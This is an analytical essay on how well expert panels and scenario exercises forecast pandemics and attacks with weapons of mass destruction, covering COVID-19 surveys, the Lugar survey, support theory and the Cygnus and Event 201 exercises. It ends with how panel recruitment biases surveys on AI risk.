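### An American panel in early 2020

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of specialists in modelling infectious disease. The surveys ran from February to May 2020, starting before any large US model of the pandemic was public. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions with equal weights.

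In five of the surveys, the experts forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The panel's medians were between 150,000 and a little over 250,000, and the count at the end of the year was 336,802. All five medians were too low, but all five of the panel's ranges contained the true number, partly because the ranges were very wide. On 16 March the bottom of the range was 6,000 deaths, and on 30 March the top was 1.7 million.

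The panel's probabilities for particular thresholds were more useful. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, it gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. Deaths passed both thresholds, so the forecasts earned Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.30. The second is slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% always earns. But a model the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August, so an official would have done better to listen to the panel.

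The experts also forecast how many cases the US would have reported by the end of each week. In the first four surveys, the panel's median was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5%, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in this average. The experts had been receiving feedback on their earlier forecasts since 9 March.

All 13 of the panel's 90% ranges for weekly cases contained the reported number. McAndrew and Reich take this as a sign that the ranges were perhaps too wide, but a perfectly calibrated panel would get 13 out of 13 about a quarter of the time. The ranges the panel released during the outbreak look less cautious. The panel's 80% range for cases by 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, but the count was 33,404, as Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) point out in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19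 pandemic?*. The two findings can both be right if the true number fell outside the 80% range but inside the 90% range.

Individual experts did worse than the panel. McAndrew and Reich compared the experts with an imaginary unskilled forecaster, who spreads probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that any expert gave. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert's forecast of weekly cases was worse than the unskilled forecaster's. The equally weighted average of the experts' forecasts ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, and its average rank was better than that of any expert who had answered ten or more surveys.

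In McAndrew and Reich's surveys, performance weights did not significantly improve on equal weights, because the experts who did well in one survey did not consistently do well in others. Most studies with Cooke's Classical Model have found that performance weights do better than equal weights. However, McAndrew and Reich kept changing the questions and answer formats while the epidemic was also changing, so past scores were less likely to predict later performance.

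*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared human forecasts directly with models, one on flu in the US and two on COVID-19 in Germany, Poland and the UK. People tended to beat the models at forecasting cases, but in both COVID-19 studies a combination of several models was better at forecasting deaths. A likely reason is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can forecast them from cases already reported.

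### British experts and the public

Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public four questions in April 2020. Each person gave a best guess, then a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth.

| Outcome by the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Best later estimate | Experts' ranges that contained it | Public's ranges that contained it |
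|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

The experts were more accurate on every question, but badly overconfident. On average, 1.8 of an expert's four ranges contained the outcome, when three should have. Of the four outcomes, only deaths were counted. Recchia and colleagues calculated the other three from a later estimate of how deadly the virus was, so those comparisons are approximate.

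The experts' advantage was smallest on the number of deaths, which was probably what most people wanted to know. Members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test gave a median estimate of 25,000, not far below the experts' 30,000. The experts did much better on how deadly the virus was, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have known of early published estimates. Knowing the published research is a benefit of expertise, but it is different from being able to predict how an epidemic will develop.

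Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media. Sixty-five were statisticians and only 19 were epidemiologists. The experts answered quickly, had little incentive to be right, and gave their best guess before their range. The IDEA protocol avoids that order because it encourages narrow ranges. A formal panel with a facilitator might have been less overconfident.

The comparison also leaves out experienced forecasters. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, beat infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. However, the modellers did better on US deaths in 2020. In early May, the median forecast was 256,000 from McAndrew and Reich's panel and 197,000 from Metaculus users. Both groups' 80% ranges contained the final count, but the Metaculus range was much narrower.

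### Quantities that nobody counts

McAndrew and Reich's panel also estimated how many Americans had caught the virus, including those never tested. Its estimates were close to those of the models available at the time. Most models fitted a year later gave estimates for early March 2020 that were 100 to 1,000 times higher.

The panel and the early models therefore shared a very large error. The typical expert reported relying far more on models and experience than on intuition, so the panel may have agreed with the models because the experts had read them. An official who treated the panel as independent confirmation would have been too confident in both.

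The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a similar problem with foodborne disease. It set up a group in 2007 to estimate the worldwide burden, but many of the germs also reach people through water, animals or other people. WHO's *Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food to the Burden of Disease* describes how the group used Cooke's Classical Model to divide cases between food and these other routes. Its experts estimated each route's share of eleven diarrhoeal diseases, seven other infections and lead poisoning in 14 regions of the world.

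According to *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, the uncertainties might be large, and WHO needed defensible estimates of them. The model's seed questions help make the estimates defensible, but the experts' answers can never be checked against a final count because nobody can trace every infection in a region to a meal or a well.

### Preparedness scores and pandemic deaths

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. It scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. An international panel of experts advised on the index, which ranked the US first and the UK second.

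Because the scores are not probabilities, researchers checked whether countries with high scores had fewer COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* found that these countries tended to have more deaths in the first half of 2020, with a correlation of 0.31 between a country's score and its deaths per million people.

The correlation between index scores and death rates depends on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the larger European Union countries and the UK it was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The index's makers would have hoped for a negative correlation, which means that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

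A country's reported COVID-19 death toll also depends on how well it records deaths and how old its population is. Countries with few laboratories report few COVID-19 deaths, even when many people die of the disease. Countries with high scores on the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) also tend to be richer and have older populations, and COVID-19 was much more dangerous to older people. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19*, conclude that the apparent link between high scores and more deaths was largely an artefact of misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

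*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how much these corrections matter. It compares countries 300 days after their first case, adjusting for income.

| Death rate used | Change for each 10% on the index | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing reports | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
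| Corrected for missing reports and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

The corrections are sensible, and they remove most of the evidence that the index was misleading. But they don't show that it was a good forecast, because researchers made them after seeing the puzzling result, and the remaining effect is small and uncertain. A health minister could reasonably use the index to find gaps in a country's laboratories or hospitals, but in 2019 it was a poor guide to which countries would lose the most people.

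### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in security and weapons proliferation. He had co-written the law under which the US helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the answers of the 85 who replied. They answered once, without discussion or feedback, so the survey was not a Delphi. Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued, and he warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

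| Type of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The experts disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. On the risk of a nuclear attack within ten years, one expert answered 0% and four answered 100%. The medians for a chemical attack oddly imply that all the risk fell in the first five years. This may be an artifact of using medians, since slightly different groups answered the five-year and ten-year questions.

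Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reviewed the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and found that none of these attacks had occurred in the nearly twenty years since. Using the ten-year averages as forecasts gives Brier scores between 0.09 and 0.16, which look respectable but are worse than the perfect score of zero that answering 0% to every question would have earned.

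Lugar also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, a question that gets less attention but tests the experts better.

| Period | Median forecast | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 1 |
| 10 years | 4 | 1 |
| 20 years | 6 | 1 |

The only new nuclear state is North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. Counting it as new favors the experts, because it had already announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. Of the 77 experts who gave a ten-year forecast, 69 expected two or more new nuclear states, as did 60 of the 63 who gave a twenty-year forecast.

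If six was the right number of new nuclear states to expect, and countries acquired weapons independently, the chance of seeing one or none would be less than 2%. One country's bomb may prompt its neighbours to build their own, which would make the count more variable and a low count less surprising. The low count is still fairly strong evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. Lugar had described the five- and ten-year answers as "extremely consistent", but the experts' agreement was again a poor sign of accuracy.

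### What counts as an attack

Lugar's nuclear question was about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", and it is hard to dispute whether that has happened. The biological and chemical questions were about a "major" terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities", and the radiological one was about a dirty bomb that "affects a major portion of a city". He did not say how many deaths counted as numerous or how much of a city counted as a major portion.

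The score on the chemical question depends on which attacks count. In 2006 and 2007, insurgents in Iraq exploded trucks carrying chlorine, although the blasts killed more people than the gas did. In 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people at Ghouta, near Damascus, but Western governments blamed the Syrian state, so it would not count as terrorism. Booker and colleagues judged that no qualifying attack occurred, which is a reasonable reading of the question. If a judge counted the chlorine bombs, however, the Brier score for the average ten-year chemical forecast would rise from 0.09 to 0.48.

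Readers can also misreport what the experts were forecasting. An appendix from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) lists later uses of the survey. It quotes a 2005 paper that reported the experts' 29.2% estimate as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the estimate was for an attack anywhere in the world.

The threshold matters even more for biological attacks. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. At that rate, at least one such attack in any ten years is almost certain, but the same record gives no reason to think an attack that kills large numbers of people is likely. Two experts who agree completely about the risk could therefore answer 99% and 1%, if one was thinking of any attack and the other of a mass-casualty attack.

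Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) published a Delphi study, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, in *Science* while the US government was reviewing research that makes viruses more dangerous. They argued that weighing the security risks of such research required first judging how likely bioweapons were to threaten national security and how easily someone could misuse legitimate work.

No biological attack is publicly known to have caused mass casualties in the ten years after the study, from August 2015 to August 2025. This is evidence about the likelihood of a large attack, but hardly any evidence about the misuse of research. Even if an attack had happened, investigators would have had to show that the attackers used published findings and could not have succeeded without them.

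### What one quiet decade proves

Suppose that one panel gives a 30% chance of a major biological attack in the next ten years and another gives 3%. The decade passes without one. The first panel had given that outcome a 70% chance and the second had given it 97%, so the evidence favours the second by

0.97 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4 to 1.

Someone who initially thought the panels equally likely to be the better guide should now give the second about a 58% chance. The panels' tenfold disagreement about the danger is almost as unresolved as before.

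Ten independent non-events would favour the second panel by about 26 to 1, because the ratios multiply and 1.386 to the power of 10 is about 26. The first panel had given an attack ten times the probability that the second had, so a single attack would favour the first panel by 10 to 1.

Independent cases are hard to find. Splitting the decade into ten one-year questions doesn't produce them, because a steady 30% risk per decade is about 3.5% a year, and multiplying the ten yearly ratios gives 1.4 again. Asking about nuclear, biological and radiological attacks in the same decade helps only a little, because the same terrorist groups and police forces affect all three.

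The problem gets worse as the risks get smaller. If the panels estimate 3% and 0.3%, one decade without an event favours the lower figure by only 1.03 to 1, and it would take about 110 independent non-events to reach 20 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to panels on AI-assisted biological attack.

People often infer too much when an event doesn't happen. The median expert in the Lugar survey gave a nuclear attack within five years a 10% chance, and so gave a 90% chance to there being none. After four years without an attack, Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the survey's estimates to be valid, but this was true only for the experts who had answered 100%.

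Booker and colleagues also overstate their case when they call the experts' predictions poor and argue that nearly all the experts should have answered below 10%. If the risk of a nuclear attack had been 16.4% in every five-year period, the chance of twenty years without one would have been 0.836⁴, or about 49%. Booker and colleagues give an illustrative calculation that treats the spread of the experts' answers as uncertainty about the true risk and updates it on the lack of attacks. This lowers the average ten-year estimate for nuclear attack from 29.2% to 23.2%.

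The survey's combined figure is more open to criticism. Lugar wrote that the risk of at least one attack of any of the four types was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these numbers came from. Combining the medians as if the four risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, which Lugar may have rounded, although he warned that the risks were not independent.

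A 70% forecast leaves a 30% chance of a decade without an attack, so such a decade is not very surprising. But if the combined risk had stayed at 50% in every five-year period, there would have been only a 6% chance of twenty years without any attack, which suggests the combined figure was too high. However, the experts did not forecast attacks beyond ten years, and the calculation assumes that the Iraqi chlorine bombs don't count.

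Inglesby and Relman argue in *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately* that a lack of past attacks is not a sufficient reason to dismiss the danger. A decade without an attack hardly lowers a risk of a few per cent, which supports their argument. But for the same reason, the record can't justify a high estimate. An expert who estimates the risk at 30% needs other evidence, such as what terrorist groups have tried to obtain and how difficult the weapons are to make.

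### Whether the warnings prevented the attacks

Lugar hoped his survey would lead to stronger efforts against proliferation, and nearly four-fifths of his experts thought their own countries were spending too little on such efforts. If governments responded by guarding weapons and materials better, the experts may have been right about the danger and reduced it by warning of it, which would make their forecast one of Cuhls's self-destroying prophecies.

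However, Lugar had asked for the probability of an attack, which should already have reflected the precautions the experts expected governments to take. By Lugar's account, the US and Russia had destroyed 6,624 nuclear warheads under his programme by 2005, so further work of that kind was no surprise. Better security excuses the forecasts only if governments did more than the experts had expected.

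In a December 2008 report, a US commission warned that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013 "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency" (quoted in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*). According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, the text of the report arguably did not substantiate this prediction.

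The condition also makes the prediction almost impossible to refute. If an attack had come, the commission would have been right, and since none came, its defenders can say that the world acted. To make the warning testable, the commission would have needed to specify in 2008 which actions would count as decisive.

Organisers can avoid some of this by asking for two forecasts, one for each policy. In May 2020, McAndrew and Reich asked experts to forecast daily COVID-19 cases in Texas for mid-June under two policies. The panel's median was 1,358 if the state went on loosening its restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, and the forecast of 1,358 was 23% too low.

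Scoring a conditional forecast requires deciding which policy the government followed. For Georgia, the panel forecast 1,044 daily cases if the state loosened restrictions and 487 if it did not. Georgia had begun to reopen, but it then extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. McAndrew and Reich therefore compared the outcome with the forecast of 487, which was 18% off. The forecast of 1,044 would have been 75% off.

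When a panel forecasts outcomes under two policies, researchers can check only the forecast for the policy the state chooses. A governor deciding whether to reopen needs to know the difference between the two forecasts, and that difference remains a judgement. Researchers could test it indirectly if they had paired forecasts for many similar states that chose different policies.

In both the US and the UK, more people died of COVID-19 than the typical expert on the panels had predicted, even though governments closed schools and businesses. Successful warnings can't explain these errors, because they would have kept deaths below the forecasts. The evidence from the 2014 Ebola outbreak is more ambiguous. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case" forecasts were too high. International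 aid may have prevented many deaths, or the forecasters may have been too pessimistic from the start.

Failed attempts would be the most useful evidence for judging the terrorism forecasts. If better security prevented attacks, police and customs records should include cases of smugglers with stolen nuclear material and plotters who tried and failed to get a pathogen. If hardly anybody tried, the experts probably overestimated the threat.

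Such records are incomplete, because governments keep some plots secret and people who abandon an attack early leave no evidence. Researchers could still compare attempts and thefts before and after a particular security measure, in countries that adopted it and countries that did not. If successful thefts fell only where guards and locks had improved, that would be evidence that the precautions worked. Researchers would also need to show that officials acted because of the warning before giving it credit.

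## What scenario workshops predict and what they distort

Governments also prepare for epidemics and attacks with scenario workshops, which usually produce no probabilities to score. Advocates claim that the stories tend to come true, that organisations cope better with a crisis they have rehearsed, and that imagining several futures improves people's judgment. A workshop can do one of these without the others. For example, a pandemic exercise may predict nothing but still reveal that hospitals have too few masks.

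### Whether the stories come true

Researchers have rarely checked whether workshop scenarios prove accurate. In *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, Washida and Yahata (2020) asked 262 members of the Japanese public in May 2019 to rate the accuracy of 20 scenarios written between 2006 and 2014. Some scenarios came from horizon scanning, in which organisers collect unusual news items as possible early signs of social change. The rest came from more conventional forecasts of technology and industry. On average, 40 to 43% of respondents agreed that a horizon-scanning scenario was accurate, against 25 to 31% for a conventional one.

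The comparison was unfair. Three of the conventional scenarios described Japan around 2025, so respondents graded them about six years early. In one of these, robots built skyscrapers over 1,000 metres high. Many of the horizon-scanning scenarios were much easier to agree with, such as a forecast that Japanese society would become more polarised.

One of the two researchers also writes that he foresaw the COVID-19 pandemic in 2014, based on news items about infected mosquitoes, syphilis and tuberculosis, and four more about China. He had presented the idea at a workshop, so he did not make it up afterwards. But he gave no probability, and nobody has counted how many other ideas from the same database failed to come true.

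### Tetlock's experiments

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) provides better evidence, from two decades of forecasts by 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who interpret the world through one favourite theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas (Tschoegl and Armstrong, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, 2007). The foxes were usually more accurate, though neither group beat simple statistical rules.

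Tetlock then tested scenario consultants' promise that imagining a wider range of futures cures overconfidence. He asked experts to consider possible futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for Japan's economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. They then explored increasingly specific stories, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to Econlib (2006), an economics blog that quotes the book.

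That total is impossible, because only one of the outcomes can happen. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that after imagining a story, specialists raised the probability they gave it more than well-informed outsiders did, and foxes raised it more than hedgehogs did. Stories of change also gained more probability than stories in which things stayed the same. Open-mindedness had made the foxes better forecasters, but here it led them to take too many stories seriously.

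Dividing every answer by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% but leave the forecasts distorted. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 75% chance of staying together and a 25% chance of breaking up. After the exercise she still says 75% for staying together, but her probabilities for the different break-up scenarios now total 83%. Rescaling gives about 47% and 53%, which makes a break-up slightly more likely than not. Something like this happened to the foxes. When Tetlock pointed out that the experts' probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions from the exercise.

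It is less clear how much accuracy the experts lost. Econlib stresses that they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte calls the evidence limited, which seems fairer because it covers only two countries. If Quebec had seceded, the same inflated probabilities would have looked like foresight. The totals above 100% are firmer evidence of harm, because no outcome could have made them right.

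### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation, support theory, in 1994. In their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some "support", which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

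where s is support. If someone splits A into the separate possibilities A₁ and A₂, the theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂),

because naming a possibility brings to mind evidence that the general description did not. With only two options, the formula makes the probabilities add up to 100%. With more, they can exceed it. In one of Tversky and Koehler's tests, students estimated what share of American married couples had a particular number of children, with different students judging different numbers from 0 to 9. Their average answers added up to 199%.

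Suppose a workshop participant gives a nationwide power failure in the next ten years a 10% chance. In the theory's terms, the failure might have a support of 1 and its absence a support of 9. The facilitator then asks about five routes to it: a cyberattack, a solar storm, a hurricane, faulty equipment and a fuel shortage. Each sounds possible, and each has a support of 0.5 against 9.5 for everything else, so she gives each one 5%. If the routes can't overlap, her answers imply a chance of

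5 × 5% = 25%.

The five routes would have to average 2% each to agree with her original 10%. But 2% and 5% feel much the same to someone considering a single route, so she is unlikely to notice the inconsistency. The same can happen when a panel divides AI risk into 24 domains and estimates each one separately.

The organiser has to define the routes carefully before calling this an error. If they are independent causes that could all occur in the same decade, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If they tend to occur together, the total could be 10%, and her answers would be consistent. The organiser can avoid the overlap by defining each route by what triggers the first nationwide failure.

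Even then, the arithmetic only shows that 10% and 25% can't both be right. The original 10% may have been too low because she had forgotten about solar storms. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several reasons, people gave far too little extra probability to "all other problems". Splitting an event into routes can therefore correct an omission as well as inflate a total. A base rate, such as how often large power grids have failed in the past, would help show which had happened.

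Detail also makes each scenario seem more likely than it should. Adding a condition can never make an event more probable, and people who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this fallacy with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

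Pairing a gloomy story with a cheerful one may not cancel these effects. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, suggests that people may move back towards the middle after reading the opposing story, or that the contrast may push them further towards the extreme. The review calls for more research on when scenarios make forecasts more accurate.

### Scenario training with a warning

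Scenario thinking doesn't have to make forecasts worse. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which Tetlock's team randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training in the first year of the IARPA tournament. The scenario course, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against overpredicting change and against assigning mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability course taught people to look up base rates and average several estimates.

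These are the average scores of forecasters who worked alone, grouped by when they made the forecast. For yes-or-no questions, the scale is double that of the Brier score defined earlier, and lower is still better.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the conditions, scenario training was significantly better than no training, and probability training was significantly better than scenario training. But the gains from the scenario course were small, and in the last week scenario-trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones (0.24 against 0.22). The results don't show whether imagining more futures helped or whether the gains came entirely from the warnings. Unlike workshop participants, the forecasters also didn't spend a day on one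 vivid story. For the second year, the team kept the probability course and dropped the scenario one.

### Three pandemic exercises before COVID-19

The argument that workshops help people prepare doesn't depend on probabilities. British and American organisers ran three large pandemic exercises in the years before COVID-19, so researchers can compare what participants learned with what happened next.

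| Exercise | Imagined disease | Deaths in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnus, UK government, October 2016 | Pandemic flu | 200,000 to 400,000 in the UK |
| Crimson Contagion, US government, January to August 2019 | Flu that began in China | 586,000 in the US |
| Event 201, Johns Hopkins University and partners, October 2019 | A new coronavirus from pigs in Brazil | 65 million worldwide in 18 months |

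Scoring these death tolls as forecasts would be a mistake, because the organisers wanted numbers large enough to strain the system. The American count of COVID-19 deaths passed 586,000 in May 2021, but that is a coincidence, since the imagined disease and the timetable of its outbreak were both different.

The weaknesses participants found were often real. About 950 people took part in Cygnus, and its report concluded that the UK's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. The report singled out social care, which would have to take in patients as hospitals filled up. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many of them untested. In Crimson Contagion, federal agencies were unsure who was in charge and states struggled to obtain protective equipment, and both problems recurred in the spring of 2020.

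Officials acted on only some of this. After Cygnus, they drafted emergency legislation and later used it to prepare the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the UK's COVID-19 inquiry heard in 2023 that they had fully carried out only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations when the pandemic arrived. US officials had much less time, because the draft report on Crimson Contagion was dated October 2019, three months before the first confirmed US case. The organisers of Event 201 published their recommendations in January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

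The scenarios also left out some decisions and possibilities. Cygnus began in the seventh week of an outbreak that was already widespread, so participants did not have to decide whether to try to stop the virus with mass testing, contact tracing or a lockdown. The two government exercises used flu, for which drugs and vaccine factories already existed. Event 201 used a coronavirus, but its organisers ruled out a vaccine in the first year. Regulators authorised several COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

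The UK had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak, in a smaller exercise called Alice in February 2016, but choosing a more suitable scenario was evidently not enough to prepare it for Covid-19. Participants asked for plans on quarantine and contact tracing, which would have been more useful in 2020 than much of the flu planning.

South Korea is a more encouraging example. Reuters reported in March 2020 that Korean disease specialists had held an exercise in December 2019 about a family who caught an unidentified pneumonia in China, and that this helped them develop a test quickly. However, South Korea had also reformed its public health system after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. The exercise probably helped mainly because the specialists who took part were also responsible for the testing, but we can't separate its effect from that of the reforms by looking at one country.

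### Evidence from companies and business schools

Companies have used scenarios since the 1960s, but little research has examined whether they help. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a literature review, found too few large studies to combine statistically.

In a 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. Phadnis and colleagues (2017) point out that stronger companies may simply be more likely to use scenario planning. A profitable firm can more easily spare its executives for a few days of workshops.

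Experiments avoid that problem. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded as gains or as losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated their own decisions. People who have just enjoyed a thorough discussion may feel they decided well even if they didn't.

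Phadnis and colleagues found only two other experiments on managers' judgment, both with students, and these reached opposite conclusions about whether scenarios affect confidence, so they ran workshops with practitioners. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that participants stayed just as confident but often changed their choices and tended to prefer more flexible ones. Flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain, but it usually involves a trade-off, and the workshops could not show whether it was worthwhile.

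*Overcoming strategic persistence* used a business simulation, in which performance can be scored. Players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working, and those who had imagined different futures were better at switching. The benefit depended on their earlier performance.

Results inside real organisations are weaker. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people at four organisations before and after about four months of scenario work and found no significant change in how agile they thought their organisation was. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found that participants at four companies shifted towards relying on intuition. That is not obviously an improvement, since vivid stories distorted the intuitions of Tetlock's experts.

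### Whether a scenario can avoid being a forecast

Herman Kahn, who helped invent the method, told critics that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device" (quoted in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures (2008)*). He saw it as an aid to disciplined imagination, much as Cuhls sees foresight. This is a good defence when participants only need something to react to. *The Scenario Culture (2019)* gives the example of planning for nuclear accidents. Participants can learn that an evacuation route is too narrow even if nobody knows how likely an accident is.

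Legal Planet's *Scenarios* (2018) makes a similar case for the US government's energy projections, which have a very poor record as predictions. The projections assume no changes in policy or technology and no political upheavals, although some such change is almost certain within 10 or 20 years. They are useful as a baseline for measuring the effect of, say, an oil boycott.

Many readers treat scenarios as forecasts. RenewEconomy's *How energy and emission projections and scenarios distort climate debate* says that critics of Australian emissions scenarios focused on the baseline and seemed to overlook the alternatives. After COVID-19 appeared, so many people took Event 201 for a prediction or proof of a plot that Johns Hopkins had to say publicly that it had not predicted 65 million deaths from the new virus.

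Organisers sometimes add to the confusion. Japan's ninth foresight exercise included scenarios of daily life in 2025 based on its Delphi results. NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) states in its summary that the consensus of 2,900 experts "shows that society in around 2025 will have" certain features. One was that society would be in the early stages of coping with disasters caused by environmental change, a claim so vague that it was almost certain to come true.

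A deeper problem with Kahn's defence is that nobody has time to rehearse everything. British officials focused mostly on flu because their national risk assessment ranked it as the leading pandemic threat. That ranking was a judgment about likelihood as well as harm, and it determined which plans the country had in 2020. Organisers who want to keep such judgments out of the scenario can still ask participants for them separately, ideally before presenting it.

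## How recruitment, wording and averaging bias a panel

Asking panellists for probabilities before presenting a story keeps the story from inflating their estimates. Organisers can still bias the result through whom they recruit, how they word the questions and how they combine the replies.

### Who takes part

Karlheinz Steinmüller of the German foresight consultancy Z_punkt points out in slides on manipulation that organisers can rig a Delphi by inviting only experts whose opinions they already know. They can also offer incentives that attract some experts more than others. An honest organiser can bias a panel by accident, by recruiting through one employer, training programme or circle of friends.

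For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people who work on AI and got 111 replies. About ten came from AI safety researchers, most of whom had done the same Cambridge fellowship. People who trained together have probably read the same arguments, so ten of their opinions provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

Field asked whether people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A panel of academics would therefore slightly agree on average, while a panel split equally between academics and safety researchers would average 2.42 and disagree.

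The least concerned people in Field's sample were also the least familiar with safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as self-preservation. Field thinks better explanations of such concepts would help. But lack of concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, because someone who finds the arguments weak has little reason to learn their vocabulary. The most concerned people knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. An organiser who selects for either kind of knowledge may therefore also be selecting for an opinion, and can check by recording how much each panellist knows about both subjects and comparing that with their answers.

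Experts who volunteer predictions in public may also differ from those who predict only when asked. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, cites only one piece of evidence for this, Michie's 1973 poll of 63 experts working in or around AI. Seventeen expected adult-level AI within 20 years, but 26 thought it would take more than 50.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys

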